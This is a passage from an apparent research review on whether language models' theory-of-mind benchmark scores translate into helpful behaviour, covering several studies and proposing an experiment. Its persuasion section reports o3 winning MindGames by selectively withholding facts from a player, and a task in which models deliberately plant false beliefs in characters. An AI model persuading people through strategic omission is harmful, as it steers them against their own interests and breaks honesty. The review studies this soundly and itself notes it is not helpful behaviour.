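| A reminder of the model's own answer about awareness | 42.2 | 84.1 | 25.8 |
| Step by step, considering what each person is aware of | 86.7 | 77.8 | 79.9 |
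| Both the reminder and the specific instruction | 94.7 | 96.5 | 90.7 |

These models could make the inference, but they needed someone to tell them which one to make. Putting the hint about awareness in the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, worked much less well, raising Claude only to 52.2% and GPT-4o to 20.5%. This is a problem for an assistant, because a person struggling to open a jar won't tell it to consider what she wants.

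*SimpleToM* tests awareness, though, and its characters have obvious goals. A matching test for goals would resemble the stories about Dora and the toy car, where the question is who ends up with the car. GPT-5 is also several releases old. Even so, the gap is large enough that a developer should check whether a newer model has closed it.

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, test something closer to a failed action. In their simulations, one character says something like "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If only the listener knows this, the listener should explain that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. The model picks the listener's next action from four options and is not asked what the speaker wants or believes. GPT-4o-mini often picked actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs. Because it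 also had to interpret an indirect request, some of its mistakes may have come from misunderstanding the language rather than from failing to act on a belief.

### Predicting "Rock" and not playing "Paper"

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they measure only *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict what others will do. *Functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to what they do, is what matters when a model is used. Testers take for granted that a person who can predict a partner's behaviour will use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues think testers can't assume this about language models.

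They measure literal theory of mind by comparing predicted actions with real ones. For functional theory of mind they use *regret*, the reward that an agent misses by not playing the best response:

$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *r* is the reward the agent gets in a round, and *r*\* is what the best possible player would have got against the same partner.

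The simplest game is Rock, Paper, Scissors, played for 100 rounds against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays Rock, the best player wins every round with Paper. A player who picks at random averages 0, a regret of 1 per round.

| | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
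|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 70B almost always predicted correctly what was coming, but it played hardly better than chance. The Chat version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, played slightly better even though its predictions were slightly less accurate. Evidently these models' predictions had little to do with their moves.

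These models are old, but even with newer ones the game shouldn't be treated as a test of helpfulness. The opponent is a rival, so a good player makes it lose. The rules also define exactly what counts as a good result, whereas a helper has to work out what the other person would count as one. And the program that did best only tracks which moves have worked, without representing anybody's goals or beliefs, so low regret doesn't require theory of mind in the ordinary sense. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they care about the behaviour and not about how an agent produces it. High regret is more informative, because a model that can't beat an opponent that always plays Rock isn't using even a very easy prediction.

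Yin and colleagues looked for a similar gap in newer models with their scheduling task. On one set of 455 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 identified every person's beliefs correctly but found the best schedule for only 309 (67.9%). On a smaller set of 335 cases, it found the best schedule for 232 without help and for 283 when the researchers supplied the correct beliefs in symbols. The remaining 52 errors can't come from not knowing what people believed, so part of the difficulty was scheduling itself.

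Their other task takes place in a simulated household, where the model tells people which objects to fetch and can pass on information or have them explore. When the researchers supplied everyone's beliefs and asked where a particular person would expect to find an object, all six models were right in at least 216 of 218 cases. Running the household was another matter:

| | Tasks completed out of 40 | With beliefs supplied |
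|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 40 |

In 35 of its 40 attempts under each condition, the 9B model spent its turns exploring and never assigned anyone a job. The three frontier models, however, used what they knew to act successfully. For them, the third premise seems fairly likely to hold in simple household tasks, but less likely when acting well requires solving a hard planning problem.

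### Planning to change someone's mind

A helper sometimes has to change what a person knows, for example by telling her that the jam is in the fridge. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested a competitive version of this skill with a game called MindGames.

A persuader tries to get another player to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models and the speed of their development, so there are nine facts. The other player doesn't know four of them. The player will switch to the persuader's favourite if the persuader reveals the right two, but will choose a different proposal if the persuader reveals all four.

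In the first experiment, the other player was a program that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned preferences. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The persuader either saw the program's information and preferences or had to ask about them.

| Share of games won | Persuader sees what the player knows and wants | Persuader has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 65% | 6% |
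| People | 22% | 29% |

Revealing facts at random would win at most about 10% of games. When it had to ask, o3 asked fewer questions per game than people did (4.7 versus 6.1) and revealed twice as many facts. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Overmark and colleagues, 2025) had found the same reversal with the older o1.

These results suggest that o3 could use a stated goal but was poor at discovering an unstated one. Moore and colleagues note other possible explanations, including weak multi-step planning and a program that gave o3 very little to respond to.

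Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people who played the same role, and o3 won 51% of the games in which it had to ask, compared with 34% for human persuaders. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but o3 did significantly better than human persuaders when it could see the player's preferences. The same was true in a third experiment, where the players acted on their own opinions. They conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning around their mental states, perhaps through rhetoric. People may also reveal more about what they want than the program did. The role-playing result is somewhat uncertain because the researchers had to exclude 182 of 413 games, in which the player's first choice didn't fit the assigned preferences.

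A developer who had relied on the controlled test would have badly underestimated o3's effect on people. But winning at MindGames isn't helpful behaviour, because the persuader wins by withholding facts that would have led the other player to a proposal that suited them better.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce a given belief in a character without conversation, by moving objects and sending characters from room to room. To leave Anne with a false belief about an apple, for instance, a model could send her out of the kitchen and then move the apple. Of six models, only GPT-5 did better than people. It succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks, though its performance held up less well than theirs when the context changed. All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones.

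A helper usually wants to produce true beliefs, so this gives some support to the third premise. But the researchers state the goal at the start of each task. GPT-5's score is therefore some evidence of what it could do for a person whose goal it already knew, but not of whether it would recognise that goal from a failed attempt.

### Failures in tests and failures in use

A typical test item describes one person in a few sentences and makes the failure obvious. But in InteractiveWorld and OptionWorld, agents had to notice the trouble among many other events, and many of their errors involved perceiving, remembering or connecting facts. A good score on short stories can't show whether an agent has these weaknesses.

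Even among short stories, models' accuracy depends on the subject. *SimpleToM* has ten kinds of scene, such as second-hand sales, locked devices and food in shops. Models predicted characters' behaviour nearly as well as their awareness when the story was about the quality of healthcare products, and much worse in several other scenes. The researchers suspect that safety training has made models more alert to medical topics. Three of the models were best at judging behaviour, though they still did badly, in stories about misleading containers, which resemble a well-known psychological test. An overall score therefore depends on which scenes the test-writers chose.

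The fourth premise can fail in either direction, because a test can also understate how well a model would do in practice. When Moore and colleagues replaced a program with people, o3's result rose from 6% to 51%. Similarly, someone struggling with a jar may sigh, mutter or look round for a cloth, which gives an assistant more evidence of her goal than a test item that describes only her hands.

### Training the ability and measuring the help

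Each piece of this evidence concerns only one premise. A more direct approach is to improve a model's theory of mind and see whether the model becomes more helpful.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tried four methods to improve theory of mind in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. One prompt had the model reflect on what might happen next, and another had it take the user's perspective. The other two methods trained the model on theory-of-mind problems, either by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from example answers, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards its good answers. They couldn't use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o. The methods raised scores on existing theory-of-mind benchmarks.

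The methods did little to improve practical help. On conversations about maths, physics and moral problems, GPT-4o's accuracy changed from 83.2% by −0.6 to +0.3 points, and Llama's fell from 71.4% by 0.4 to 1.8 points. No method significantly improved results on these problems, coding or document editing. Results were better for emotional support. With either prompt, GPT-4o's average rating on one set of counselling conversations rose from 7.37 to 7.58. But reinforcement learning lowered Llama's rating for ethical conduct on another set from 5.92 to 5.52. When 100 people chatted with the models and ranked the replies, they showed no significant preference.

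The maths result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fully stated problem leaves little to infer about the person asking. The coding and editing tasks are fairer tests, since their opening requests omit some requirements.

Zeng and colleagues used tasks from the same two sources and got a positive result with a different kind of training. Their assistant, built on Qwen3-8B, writes a draft, predicts the user's reply to it, and revises the draft if it expects a complaint. During training, it learns from the replies that the user really gives. On maths problems it reached 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for a model that had ordinary reinforcement learning. That comparison also includes the benefit of drafting and revising, so a stricter one is with an assistant that drafts, predicts and revises in the same way but had no training in prediction:

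| | Without training in prediction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| Code tests passed | 47.0% | 51.1% |
| Overlap with the intended document, out of 100 | 18.0 | 19.1 |

The gains are modest given the size of the study, which had standard errors of around 1.7 points on maths and 3.1 on coding. But the score rose in all six comparisons of this kind, including three in which the assistant got no reward for saving the user effort. Training in prediction also cut the number of replies the user had to write by 8% on coding and 17% on writing.

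Both results can be right. Gong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about characters in stories, while Zeng and colleagues trained theirs to predict how the user would react and to act on that prediction. If models often don't use what they can infer, training them to use it should help more than training them to infer. But the two studies used different base models, so the kind of training may not explain the whole difference. The user in Zeng and colleagues' study was also another language model, which may be easier to predict than a person. Zeng and colleagues didn't measure theory-of-mind scores, so their result doesn't show that a higher score leads to better help.

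### Two traps in comparing models

A researcher could instead score many models on a theory-of-mind test, measure how well each one helps people, and calculate the correlation. None of the studies described here does this on a large scale. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) analyses users' prompts to measure theory of mind in the users, not in the models.

Scores near the ceiling can be poor predictors because they vary little between models. On *SimpleToM*, GPT-4o and o1-preview both answered 95.6% of the awareness questions correctly, but GPT-4o correctly predicted 49.5% of people's actions and o1-preview 84.1%. A developer could not have used the awareness scores to choose between the two models.

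Chance makes this worse. Suppose several models' true abilities centre on 96% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test has 105 questions, as CogToM's set on failed actions does. Luck with the questions adds a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Even if true ability completely determined how well each model helped, the expected correlation between score and help would be only about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{1^2+1.9^2}}\approx 0.47$$

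Harder questions would help by spreading out the models' scores, but narrowing the measure can reduce the spread. When *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* restricted its measure to reasoning about mental states, the standard deviation between users fell from 0.94 to 0.37.

The other problem is that general capability can raise both the test score and helpfulness. If it correlates at 0.9 with each, they will correlate at 0.81 with each other, even if goal attribution contributes nothing to the help.

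In Yin and colleagues' household results, the share of people's beliefs that a model identified correlates at 0.82 with the number of tasks it completed. The share of plain facts it got right, such as where an object really was, correlates at 0.85. With only six models, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.02 to 0.98. The pattern disappears among the three frontier models, which all completed 37 or 38 of the 40 tasks. Claude identified 71.2% of the beliefs and Gemini 99.4%, but Claude completed one more task than Gemini.

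### A study of failed actions that could settle it

The best way to control for general capability is to train two copies of one model on the same stories about failed actions. One copy would be trained on questions about what each person wanted, with the objects, causes of failure and intended results varied so that no shortcut works. The other would be trained on equally difficult questions about how the objects moved. If only the first copy then improved on new questions about goals, the two copies would differ mainly in their ability to attribute goals.

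Both copies would then assist real people in a simulated kitchen. The people would work from recordings of real failures, so that neither the researcher nor a language model had written the mistakes. The people wouldn't ask for help. Some scenes would be controls like Warneken and Tomasello's, and in others the person would give up on the jam. Each copy's score would be the share of scenes in which it gave help the person wanted, minus the share in which it interfered.

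In half of the scenes, the researcher would also tell the assistant what the person wants. If an assistant scores well on the test but doesn't help, comparing the two halves would show whether it failed to infer the person's goal or failed to act on it.

| What the copy trained on goals does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Helps more than the other copy, but only when it has to infer the goal | Better goal attribution caused the extra help. |
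| Helps more even when both copies know the goal | The training changed something else, such as how readily it acts. |
| Helps no more, although both copies do much better when they know the goal | It can attribute goals in a test but doesn't do so, or doesn't use them, when nobody asks. |
| Helps no more, and both copies do badly even when they know the goal | Neither copy can turn a known goal into the right action. |

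Such a study would have to be fairly large. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in successful help from 50% to 60% requires about 390 scenes for each copy. Showing that the copy's advantage is ten points larger when it has to infer the goal takes about twice as many for each copy in each half of the study, or roughly 3,100 scenes in all.
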